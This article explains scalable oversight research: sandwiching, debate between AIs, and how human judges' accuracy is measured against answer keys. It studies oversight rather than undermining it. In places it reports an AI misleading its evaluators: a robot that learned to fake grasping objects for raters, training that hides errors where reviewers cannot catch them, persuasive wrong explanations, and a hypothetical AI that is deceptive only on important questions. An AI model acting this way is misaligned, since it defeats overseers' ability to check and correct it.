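# Experiments with human judges as tests of whether AI explanations help people supervise more capable AI

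## Why people with less knowledge stand in for future supervisors

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers use human judgments to train AI systems and check their work, but those judgments lose their value when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. One proposed remedy is to have the AI explain itself by giving reasons, answering questions, quoting evidence or arguing against another AI. To test whether this helps, researchers ask people who lack some relevant knowledge to decide whether an AI's answers are right, then check those decisions against known solutions.

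In these studies, the judge is the person (or, in some studies, a weaker AI) who decides whether an answer is right. The overseen model is the AI that gave the answer. An explanation is anything an AI gives the judge besides the answer. Ground truth is the answer key, which the experimenter has but the judge cannot see when deciding.

### How human judgments enter AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way of turning human opinion into AI behaviour. People pick the better of two outputs from a model. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked them to choose the clip "in which better things happen".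 For a robot called Hopper, better meant chiefly that its centre moved to the right, which anyone could judge by watching the clips after reading a paragraph of instructions.

Besides comparing outputs, people select training data, audit AI systems and monitor them at work, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Some tasks don't need a human judge, because a program can verify the output and developers can use the result as the training signal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set these tasks aside in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* before they turn to human raters. Their example of a harder case is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026)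 call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if they don't, as with deciding what a research paper implies. On many fuzzy questions, human judgment is systematically wrong.

### Answers that only look good

In an early failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only seemed to be holding it, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that this worked because people watched the scene from a single angle. The raters approved of clips in which the hand appeared to hold something, and training strengthened whatever they approved of, so the robot learned the deception without anyone programming it.

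Written answers can fail in the same way. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected advanced systems to give plausible answers with errors that are hard to notice. They argued that this could happen without any intent to mislead, because a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

Training can make the problem less visible. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and reviewers spot 150 of the errors, so they approve 850 answers. Training then discourages the 150 errors they caught and rewards the other 50 exactly as it rewards correct answers. If the model learns to answer correctly wherever reviewers could spot a mistake, accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, which is a real gain. But approval rises to 100%, so it no longer helps reveal the 50 wrong answers that remain. Bowkis and colleagues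 at the UK AI Security Institute argue more generally that optimising for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Giving reviewers more time would fix only part of this problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) observes that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Irving and Askell trace bad answers to several causes, including bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system for a city may take more computation than a person can manage. An explanation might supply the missing fact, draw attention to the bias or break the computation into pieces that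 a person can follow. It might equally exploit the same weaknesses, so experiments are needed to test whether explanations help.

### The missing answer key

The phrase "scalable oversight" began as a concern about the time it takes to evaluate an AI's work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose proper goal is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. That check would miss a mess under the rug that a thorough inspection would find. The user could still inspect a small sample thoroughly.

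By 2022, "scalable oversight" had come to mean a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor could spend hours or weeks inspecting such a system's work and still not know whether it was correct.

This also makes remedies hard to test. To learn whether explanations help judges, a researcher has to count how often judges are right, which is impossible when nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell pointed out that the methods are for questions with no other source of truth, because developers would train on such a source directly if there were one. Without one, nobody can measure whether a method led to the correct answer. A right answer may still exist. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research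 agenda from the AI Security Institute, assumes that an AI's output has a quality that people could know in theory, even when they cannot see it at once. For example, code either runs or fails, though a judge may be unable to tell which by reading it. But an experimenter needs to know the answer, and waiting for events to reveal it could mean waiting for the harm that oversight was supposed to prevent.

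Stronger AI systems have not removed this obstacle. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI now exceeds human performance in areas such as competition mathematics and coding. Answers in these areas can largely be checked against a reference solution or by a program. Where people have to judge who is right, a more capable AI does not come with a set of known correct answers to check their judgments against.

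Irving and Askell's solution was to use judges who know less. The experiment depends on the gap between judge and AI, and researchers can create that gap by choosing questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. A layperson who questions an AI about immunology is in something like the position of a future immunologist who questions an AI that knows more than any immunologist. Bowman and colleagues built on a version of this approach called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at the task than the judges but worse than the experts who evaluate the outcome. The comparison with future supervisors is loose, because a layperson lacks facts that some other human knows, while the future immunologist may lack ideas that no human has.

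These experiments also need suitable questions. Irving and Askell wanted the true answer to be known and the false one to be plausible, since otherwise judges would find the truth for uninteresting reasons. The side giving the explanation must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check something. If two people see a coin land and disagree about the result, a third person who didn't see it can't tell from what they say who is right.

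In 2019 AI systems could not sustain an argument in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part as well as the judge's. They tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, in which one expert told the truth, another lied and a layperson judged. In the first debate, the layperson sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert could not see what the judge was thinking, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. In the next attempt, the judge could ask questions throughout. The episode shows that an experiment's format can produce a failure that looks like a limit of human judgment.

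The paper mainly appealed to psychologists and other social scientists, on the grounds that machine learning researchers lacked the training to design such studies well. Irving and Askell announced it alongside advertisements for full-time jobs at OpenAI running the experiments. AI systems have since taken over the debaters' role, but UK AISI still recommends using people in their place when a method requires more than current models can do.

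### One trial, step by step

Suppose the judge in a trial is a lay participant, meaning someone without training in the subject, and the question is about physics. A helium balloon floats on a string inside a closed car, and the driver brakes hard. Does the balloon swing towards the windscreen or the back seat? In the experimenter's key, the correct answer is the back seat.

Before she sees anything from the AI, the judge states how likely she thinks each answer is. She has felt herself lurch forward in a braking car, so she gives "the back seat" a probability of only 30%. The overseen model then answers "the back seat" and explains that air is denser than helium, so when the car slows, the air moves towards the front and pushes the lighter balloon backwards. The judge cannot verify all of this, but it fits her knowledge that helium balloons rise because air is heavier, so she raises her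 probability to 80%. The experimenter checks the answer key and records that her first choice was wrong, that her final choice was right and that she moved 50 percentage points towards the correct answer.

A second judge gets the same question, but with a wrong answer from a model. The model's explanation is that the balloon swings towards the windscreen because everything in the car keeps its old speed when the car slows down. The principle is sound, but the explanation leaves out the air. It lowers the judge's confidence in the correct answer, the back seat, from 60% to 15%. A study needs cases like this because if the AI were always right, a judge who accepted everything without reading it would get full marks.

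Published trials follow this outline with variations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between paired statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read either a debate between two AIs or, for comparison, a single AI's case for one answer, and chose again.

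Bowman and colleagues instead had participants answer one set of questions with a chat assistant and another set alone, and showed them the correct answer after each question. The researchers acknowledged that real oversight has no such step, because no one can reveal the answer. Asking judges for a first opinion may also change the result it helps to measure. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI presented its answer and rationale before the person had attempted the problem. A judge who must commit to a probability first may therefore do better than one who sees the AI's answer before attempting the question.

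The explanation in the balloon trial was a short written argument. Researchers have tried several other kinds:

- Reasons are a written case for the answer, which the judge reads but cannot question.
- Chat replies are the AI's responses to questions that the judge puts to it.
- Quoted evidence consists of passages or search results that bear on the answer.
- A critique is an AI-written list of errors in an AI's answer.
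- Debate speeches are arguments by two AIs for opposing answers.

### Accepting an answer and labelling it for training

The same error rate matters differently depending on how a judge's verdict is used. In deployment, the judge accepts or rejects a particular piece of work. A lawyer who approves a faulty contract has one faulty contract to deal with, and can send doubtful ones to a colleague. The main difficulty may be boredom. UK AISI warns that an auditor who sees almost no faulty work will struggle to stay alert for the rare failure.

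In training, the judges' verdicts become labels, and developers use thousands of them to change the model. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but the model learns mistakes that most judges make in the same direction. Judges who are right 90% of the time could therefore be good enough or quite unsafe, depending on what their mistakes have in common. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI assistance leads people to repeat the model's errors, human-reviewed feedback may keep rewarding incorrect or unsafe behaviour.

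*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two purposes and tests debate mainly as a source of training labels. Experiments with human judges have mostly tested single decisions. Bowman and colleagues did not train their model on participants' conclusions, and Carro and colleagues used their AI debaters without further training. A good result in such an experiment is therefore direct evidence about how well judges accept or reject answers, but only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from those judges. There is also little evidence from practice, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

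This work differs from research on whether people like or trust an explanation. The second judge in the balloon trial might well have given his explanation top marks for clarity, since it was brief and appealed to a true principle, yet it made him more confident in the wrong answer. His rating would count as a success in a satisfaction survey. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, aim instead for "appropriate trust", which in practice means that people should rely on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Trust can even rise while accuracy falls. According to Bowman and colleagues, the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that simple explanations generally made people trust the AI more than it deserved, and the teams' performance suffered.

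## How a study makes the AI more capable than its judge

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. In a sandwiching study, the AI knows more than the judges but less than the experts.

Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Its training text included a huge amount of medical writing, so it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. In practice, it tended to continue a health question the way a random internet user would. Someone with less medical knowledge than the model had to find a way to get its best advice, and had no obvious way to tell whether they had succeeded.

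Cotra wanted researchers to practise on tasks where somebody can judge how well the model does. Experts would first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback, to show how well it could do. People without the expertise would then try to train it to the same standard. People who cannot program might train a model to write short programs, or people fluent in only one of English and French might train one to translate between them. She expected them to need help from AI, such as a model that explains technical terms, summarises relevant papers or gives the reasons for its decisions in words they understand.

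### Three roles and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol the following year. In it, non-expert participants understand the task and make a good-faith effort, but they cannot do it or check the model's work without help. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but does not reliably use it. Experts who can do the task themselves grade the outcome.

The protocol depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or a moderate amount of extra training, would make it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked to do the task. Bowman and colleagues found that people could get better answers from their model than it gave by itself. They took this as first evidence of misalignment, though some of the improvement may have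 come from what the participants already knew.

Experts must not take part until the results are graded. Participants can't use anything experts have written either, so non-clinicians trying to get good medical advice from a model may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. The rule is strict because a future supervisor of an AI that surpasses every immunologist will have no textbook by anyone who knows more than the AI. Participants can still get expert knowledge through the model, which was trained on textbooks but also on a lot of unreliable text.

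The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try a way of getting good answers from the model and revise it until they are convinced that it works. The experts then compare the result with a model that they have supervised carefully themselves. In the outer loop, researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because no expert will be there to report a mistake when the system is superhuman.

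### What the first experiment gave up

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol for their own experiment, which used exam questions and questions about short stories. They kept the model fixed, so participants could chat with it but could not retrain it or inspect its inner workings. This excluded many oversight strategies that might have worked. They still considered success in this setting nearly as strong as success under the full protocol, because a team that reliably reaches right answers could later produce training data. That argument is weaker if the team's remaining errors are all biased in the same direction.

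The other relaxation replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test. A key is cheap and marks every answer the same way. But without experts, researchers can't measure how well the model would have done under expert supervision, which is the proper ceiling for the experiment. For the exam questions, the nearest substitute was a guess by the test's creators that a committee of experts would score about 90%. An answer key also limits researchers to questions with one agreed answer, whereas Cotra was most interested in tasks such as giving advice or telling stories.

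In the full protocol, non-experts have to decide for themselves when their method has become reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues also removed this requirement by showing the correct answer after each question, so participants could see which of their strategies were working. The researchers did this to encourage people to explore, and suggested that later studies let participants practise on a different task.

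### Five ways to make a gap

Researchers also have to choose what the judge will lack. They have done this in at least five ways, each of which copies some feature of a superhuman AI and leaves out another.

| What the researcher does | What it copies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a text that the AI can read | Access to more material than a person can go through | Ideas that the judge would not understand even with the text open |
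| Gives the judge too little time | Speed | Work that stays out of reach however long the judge has |
| Picks a specialist subject | Knowledge and skill that take years to acquire | Knowledge that no human has |
| Picks obscure facts | Breadth of knowledge | Long or difficult reasoning |
| Uses a model that is stronger in general | An advantage in many skills at once, with the model's own mistakes | A gap of known size and a dependable answer key |

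Studies that hide a text from the judge usually use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described a version for debates in which the debaters had the whole story and the judge saw only short excerpts that the debaters picked. Every judge starts with the same handicap, and the answer key is fairly reliable because any careful reader can check it. But a judge who sees the right excerpt understands it as well as the debaters do, so their advantage comes from having read more of the story. An AI that has read ten million lines of code has this kind of advantage over its supervisor. An AI that proves a theorem with mathematics the supervisor never learned has a different kind, which remains even when the supervisor can read the whole proof.

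Time limits have a similar weakness. Bowman and colleagues gave participants the full story but only five minutes for each question, although reading the story would take 15 to 30 minutes. Participants could go straight to a passage the AI mentioned and check it. A hurried judge may also make careless mistakes that have nothing to do with the AI's advantage. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) caution that success on a task may not carry over to complex real problems if the task was hard because information was artificially limited, or if it needed no specialist expertise.

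*FindTheFlaws* is a collection of hard specialist questions with correct and flawed solutions, in which experts have marked the flaws. One part has 113 two-choice questions: 55 on surgery, ten on law and 48 on Lojban, a constructed language with a formally specified grammar. Two models each argued for both answers to every question, and specialists reviewed the arguments sentence by sentence. Each Lojban question pairs a grammatical sentence with a scrambled version of it, and the task is to pick the grammatical one. Few lay participants have come across Lojban, so general knowledge doesn't help them, and a computer program can verify the grammatical sentence. But applying grammar rules is a narrow kind of expertise. Surgery and law are closer to the work that expert supervisors will do, though participants already know something about both and can look things up.

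GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, was an attempt to write questions that people couldn't answer by looking things up. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same subfield then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from different sciences, who had tens of minutes and a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Bowman wanted this material for debate experiments because even smart, careful judges with good resources would have to rely on the debaters.

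Questions about obscure facts, such as Carro and colleagues' question about supersonic aircraft, create a shallower gap between the AI and its judge. Few people know the answer, but almost anyone could understand a document that gave it, so the gap closes if the judge can find one.

A researcher can also use a model that is better at the task than the judge, without handicapping the judge. This is closest to what supervisors will face, and the model makes its errors on its own. But the gap in ability changes with every new release, and an answer key is hardest to get where the gap is largest. For studies with AI judges, Recchia and colleagues point out that models differ widely in how well they detect errors, so those that do badly on a set of questions can judge more capable ones.

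### How judges close the gap from below

To find out whether a gap exists, the researcher needs the judges' score without help, the model's score by itself, and an estimate of the experts' score. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the figures were as follows:

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One participant, no help (average) | 57% | 49% |
| Four participants' pooled votes, no help | 66% | 50% |
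| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model clearly outperforms the participants on the story questions, but its lead on the exam questions is rather fragile. When asked the exam questions without examples, it did no better than an average participant. It scored 62% when given five sample questions with answers, and 66% when the researchers also had it reason through each question 20 times and kept the best-rated attempt. Four unaided participants matched that 66% when their answers were combined and weighted by confidence. Pooling probably helped because people know different facts. It did little for the story questions, perhaps because nobody had time to read enough of the story.

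These figures also leave out two people, one from each group of five, whom Bowman and colleagues dropped for being too good. The one in the exam group scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. In the story group, the dropped participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result, so the model had no advantage over them. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

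Keeping the two participants would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does nothing for a judge. Participants answered all their questions with the model's help before they began the unaided ones, so the scores that disqualified these two came in after the main part of the experiment. A short screening test beforehand, with a cut-off fixed in advance, would have preserved the gap between the judges and the model without letting the researchers choose which results to keep.

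### How models close it from above

In 2023, GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA, and Bowman told his audience that full demonstrations with AI debaters on these questions would have to wait for better models. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Models had saturated the test, so Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its index of model performance in September. Vals AI has also archived its leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and no longer adds new models to it.

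The experts' 65% covers the full set of questions, so it is not quite the right comparison. The Diamond subset contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did, so experts would score higher on it by construction. Still, a model that scores 96% leaves almost no room for the clearly better experts that sandwiching requires, even though the gap between a lay judge and the model is wider than ever.

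The model also now makes too few mistakes to test whether judges can catch them. At 96.3% accuracy, it gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. To get more wrong answers, researchers can use an older model, assign a model to argue for a wrong answer, or plant errors. Recchia and colleagues planted errors by having GPT-4 draft a deceptive solution to each question in their version of GPQA Diamond. They then asked experts, most of them with PhDs, to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a search engine and a calculator. The experts revised 165 of the 198 drafts. Planting errors guarantees enough mistakes to study, but an expert thought of these mistakes and could recognise them, and a strong model's own errors may look different.

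New questions restore the gap for a while at best. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the contributors of those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution every time.

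Suppose one of those problems had been used in a study with human judges. If a judge had followed the model's argument and accepted its correct answer, the researchers would have marked the judge wrong. They would also have recorded over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer that the judge would have rejected unaided.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key become more of a problem as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. A weak model gets 400 of the others wrong, so even if it answers all 30 correctly, errors in the key account for only 7% of its disagreements with the key. If a strong model gets 20 of the others wrong and answers all 30 correctly, errors in the key account for 60% of its disagreements.

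Physicists have found this pattern in practice. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers audited six widely used physics tests. In the three tests that draw on public sources, they examined 152 cases that the original grading had counted as wrong. They attributed four to the model's own errors and the other 148 to defective questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. In one case, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model gave P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading program awarded no credit.

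This does not mean that most keys are wrong, because for these tests the auditors checked only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, which is where wrong keys were most likely to be. They would therefore also have missed cases where a wrong answer matched a wrong key. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Part of that rise came from removing flawed questions, which left 116 of the original 202.

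For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues similarly chose 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so that GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question, with internet access and a median time of 29 minutes. Individual clinicians agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician chose the key's answer. The questions may have been hard, some keys may have been wrong, and many of the clinicians had trained in Britain while the questions assumed American practice. Recchia and colleagues could not separate these causes and marked the 97 questions as unreliable. By selecting questions that the model seemed to get wrong, they probably also selected questions with bad keys.

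The clinicians were also not fully independent of the model, since they read its long answer as part of the task, and even an expert's reference answer can depend on how far the expert trusts the AI. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of these questions by the official key. One clinician answered the whole set, and that clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% before that point to 58% after it, while agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no such change.

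The two expert reviewers disagreed about 18 of the 48 Lojban questions. One said that neither sentence was correct. The other replied that Lojban speakers dispute the rule in question and that the official answer was still clearly the better of the two. Researchers can leave those 18 out if they prefer.

Reviewers who agree on the answer may still disagree about the explanation. The main reviewers in surgery, law and Lojban always preferred the official answer to the alternative. But for between 16% and 23% of the sentences in the models' arguments, depending on the subject, one reviewer found a problem where the others did not. Experimenters therefore have a less certain answer key for checking whether judges rejected an argument for the right reason than for counting correct verdicts.

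### The lawyer and the business owner

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Cotra's proposal with a more basic doubt. He compared the non-experts and the model to a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows roughly what they want but little about the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The expert at the top of the sandwich is like a business owner who also knows contract law, and Wentworth expected that person to end up with a much better contract than the pair. He argued that people have faced this sort of problem for centuries without finding a good solution. He had seen it himself with product designers who depend on engineers and with customers who depend on mortgage salesmen.

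Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve sandwiching in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress on outer alignment, the problem of specifying what an AI should aim for. He expected the most impressive-looking results to come from projects that avoided the hard part, because outputs people selected for looking good would also look good to investors and engineers. He also thought many readers would miss the requirement that makes sandwiching interesting, that training must not use data from experts.

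Cotra agreed about the ban on expert data and said she should have emphasised it more. She also accepted that the problem might be hard to solve without new concepts, but she thought that attempts at sandwiching could produce some of those concepts, and Wentworth had granted that failures might teach something. They disagreed mainly about how hard the problem was. Cotra said so few people had tried that nobody knew whether it was pretty easy or very hard, while Wentworth considered the long record of owners and lawyers to be plenty of evidence. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, and that AI might one day supply the equivalent of that year at an acceptable cost.

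Good results in multiple-choice experiments are weak evidence against Wentworth's prediction. These experiments test the equivalent of whether the owner can tell good legal claims from bad ones. They can't test whether the lawyer can find out what the owner wants, because the right answer to a physics question doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, came closer to his example. In their version of the sandwich, a non-expert wants a website but can describe it only vaguely, for instance as a platform for sharing recipes. The AI asks a series of small questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options or by saying they don't know or don't care. The AI then writes the requirements document that a developer would work from. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that the document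 meets. Across 37 test cases, the method scored 67% with GPT-5, compared with 50% for ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62%, compared with 57%.

In the main experiment, however, both the user and the marker were language models, and the simulated user was given the complete list of requirements before the conversation began. Wentworth's business owner starts with only a rough idea of what they want, may work out the rest while reading a draft, and leaves no list that anyone could use to mark the contract.

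## How success is measured, and against what

An experiment with human judges can yield four scores on the same questions:

- H is the accuracy of the judges without help.
- M is the accuracy of the overseen model. A judge who always accepts the model's answer also scores M, so M is the deference baseline.
- T is the accuracy of the judges with the AI's help.
- E is the accuracy of experts.

Researchers disagree about which of these scores to compare, and the choice can turn a success into a failure.

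### Better than whom?

The most lenient test is uplift, T − H, which is positive whenever judges do better with help than without it. Complementarity is stricter, because T has to exceed both H and M.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on average, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the AI was better than the people, as scalable oversight assumes, the combination did 0.74 better than the people and 0.54 worse than the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the review found no overall effect in either direction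 among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the shortfall may be fading.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had noticed the same pattern in research on AI explanations. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people classified 51.1% of reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% when they saw a model's predictions and explanations. The model alone got 87.0%, so leaving people out would have given the most accurate labels.

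That standard is informative for oversight because, on two-choice questions, T below M means the judges rejected more right answers than wrong ones. It may still seem unfair, since nobody can defer to a system whose honesty they are trying to check. Vaccaro and colleagues accept uplift as a sensible test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI doesn't share human values. Judges who score below M may still be worth having if the wrong answers they catch are the dangerous ones, but an accuracy score can't show that because it counts every mistake equally.

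A third measure is the share of the gap closed, (T − H)/(E − H). It is 0 if help makes no difference and 1 if it brings judges up to the level of experts. Machine learning researchers use a similar formula, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. The researchers train a large model on a small model's labels, then calculate how much this closes the performance gap between the small model and a properly trained large one.

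The share helps compare studies of different difficulty, but it is sensitive to the estimate of E. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges scored 60% without help and 78% after questioning a single AI that had the text. The researchers took an accuracy of 89% for readers with the full story from earlier work and regarded it as a lower bound. The AI's help closed 62% of the gap if E is 89%, but only 45% if E is 100%.

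The formula doesn't work when the weaker party scores at least as high as the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak model scored 89.4% on a test where the strong ceiling was 89.1%, so there was no gap to recover. Human experiments have a related problem on tests where models now outperform experts, because E is no longer the best achievable score.

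### One explanation, three verdicts

All these measures average over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues separate the two. They measure under-reliance as how often judges are wrong even though the AI is right. They measure over-reliance as the increase in judges' errors, compared with unaided judges, on questions the AI gets wrong.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose that on questions the AI gets right, an explanation lifts judges from 70% to 85%. On questions it gets wrong, the explanation lowers them from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy then depends on M:

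H = 0.70M + 0.60(1 − M)

T = 0.85M + 0.40(1 − M)

| AI accuracy (the score for deferring) | Judges without help | Judges with the explanation | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 62.5% | No help |
| 65% | 66.5% | 69.25% | Explanation |
| 75% | 67.5% | 73.75% | Deferring |
| 95% | 69.5% | 82.75% | Deferring |

The judges and the explanation are the same in every row. With the explanation, judges gain 15 points on a share M of the questions and lose 20 points on the remaining 1 − M, so they break even when 15M = 20(1 − M), which gives M = 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, the explanation does harm. Complementarity also has an upper limit, where T equals M. Solving 0.40 + 0.45M = M gives M = 8/11, or about 73%. Between 57% and 73%, judges with the explanation beat both the unaided judges and the AI. Above 73%, they would do better to accept the AI's answer every time.

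A researcher who picks questions that the AI answers correctly 65% of the time would therefore report complementarity, while one who picks easier questions would report that judges only reduced accuracy, even though both would have learned the same thing about the explanation. If they published judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, with and without help, readers could calculate the result for other error rates.

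Such a calculation would still be approximate, because it assumes that the four percentages stay fixed as the AI improves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that AI judges did worse against wrong answers that an AI had chosen than against ones it had been assigned. They suspected that the questions an AI gets wrong on its own are harder than average. People may also check an AI less if they hear that it is nearly always right.

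The last row of the table is the most worrying for safety. Uplift there is more than 13 points, the largest in the table, but judges accept 60% of the AI's wrong answers when they see the explanation, compared with 40% when they don't. If an AI were honest on routine questions and deceptive on a few important ones, average accuracy would barely reflect the problem.

Jain and colleagues split cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but they acknowledge that an AI can reach a wrong verdict after finding accurate and useful evidence. A judge who uses that evidence well has relied on the AI appropriately, even though the study counts the case as an AI error.

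### How sure the judge was

In many studies judges state a probability, which allows finer measurement than marking answers right or wrong. The Brier score is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability a judge gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. The first judge in the balloon trial moved from 30% to 80% on the correct answer, and her Brier score improved from 0.49 to 0.04. The second judge, whom the AI misled, went from 60% to 15%, and his score worsened from 0.16 to 0.72. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

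The change in log-odds measures how far a judge has moved. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The first judge moved by 2.23 towards the correct answer and the second by 2.14 away from it. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is a slightly bigger step than going from 50% to 90%, because removing the last doubt takes a lot of evidence. Complete certainty has infinite log-odds, so Recchia and colleagues treated probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. The choice of limit affects the results, since a judge who is certain of the wrong answer counts as −4.6 with a limit of 1% but would count as −6.9 with a limit of 0.1%.

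Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored judges under a rule that made reporting honest probabilities the best policy. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they put on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue the session. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who always says 95% and is right 78% of the time does slightly worse, averaging −1.01 even before any penalty for continuing, because each correct answer loses only 0.07 points but each mistake loses 4.32. In three of the study's four settings, real judges were right 74% to 80% of the time, but their average scores were between −1.16 and −1.24. The penalty for continuing explains only part of these low scores.

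Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so a judge is right on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Researchers usually summarise it with expected calibration error. They sort judgments into bands by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. A well-calibrated judge can be useful despite many mistakes, because an organisation can send cases judged with low confidence elsewhere. In one of Khan and colleagues' settings, discarding judgments with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

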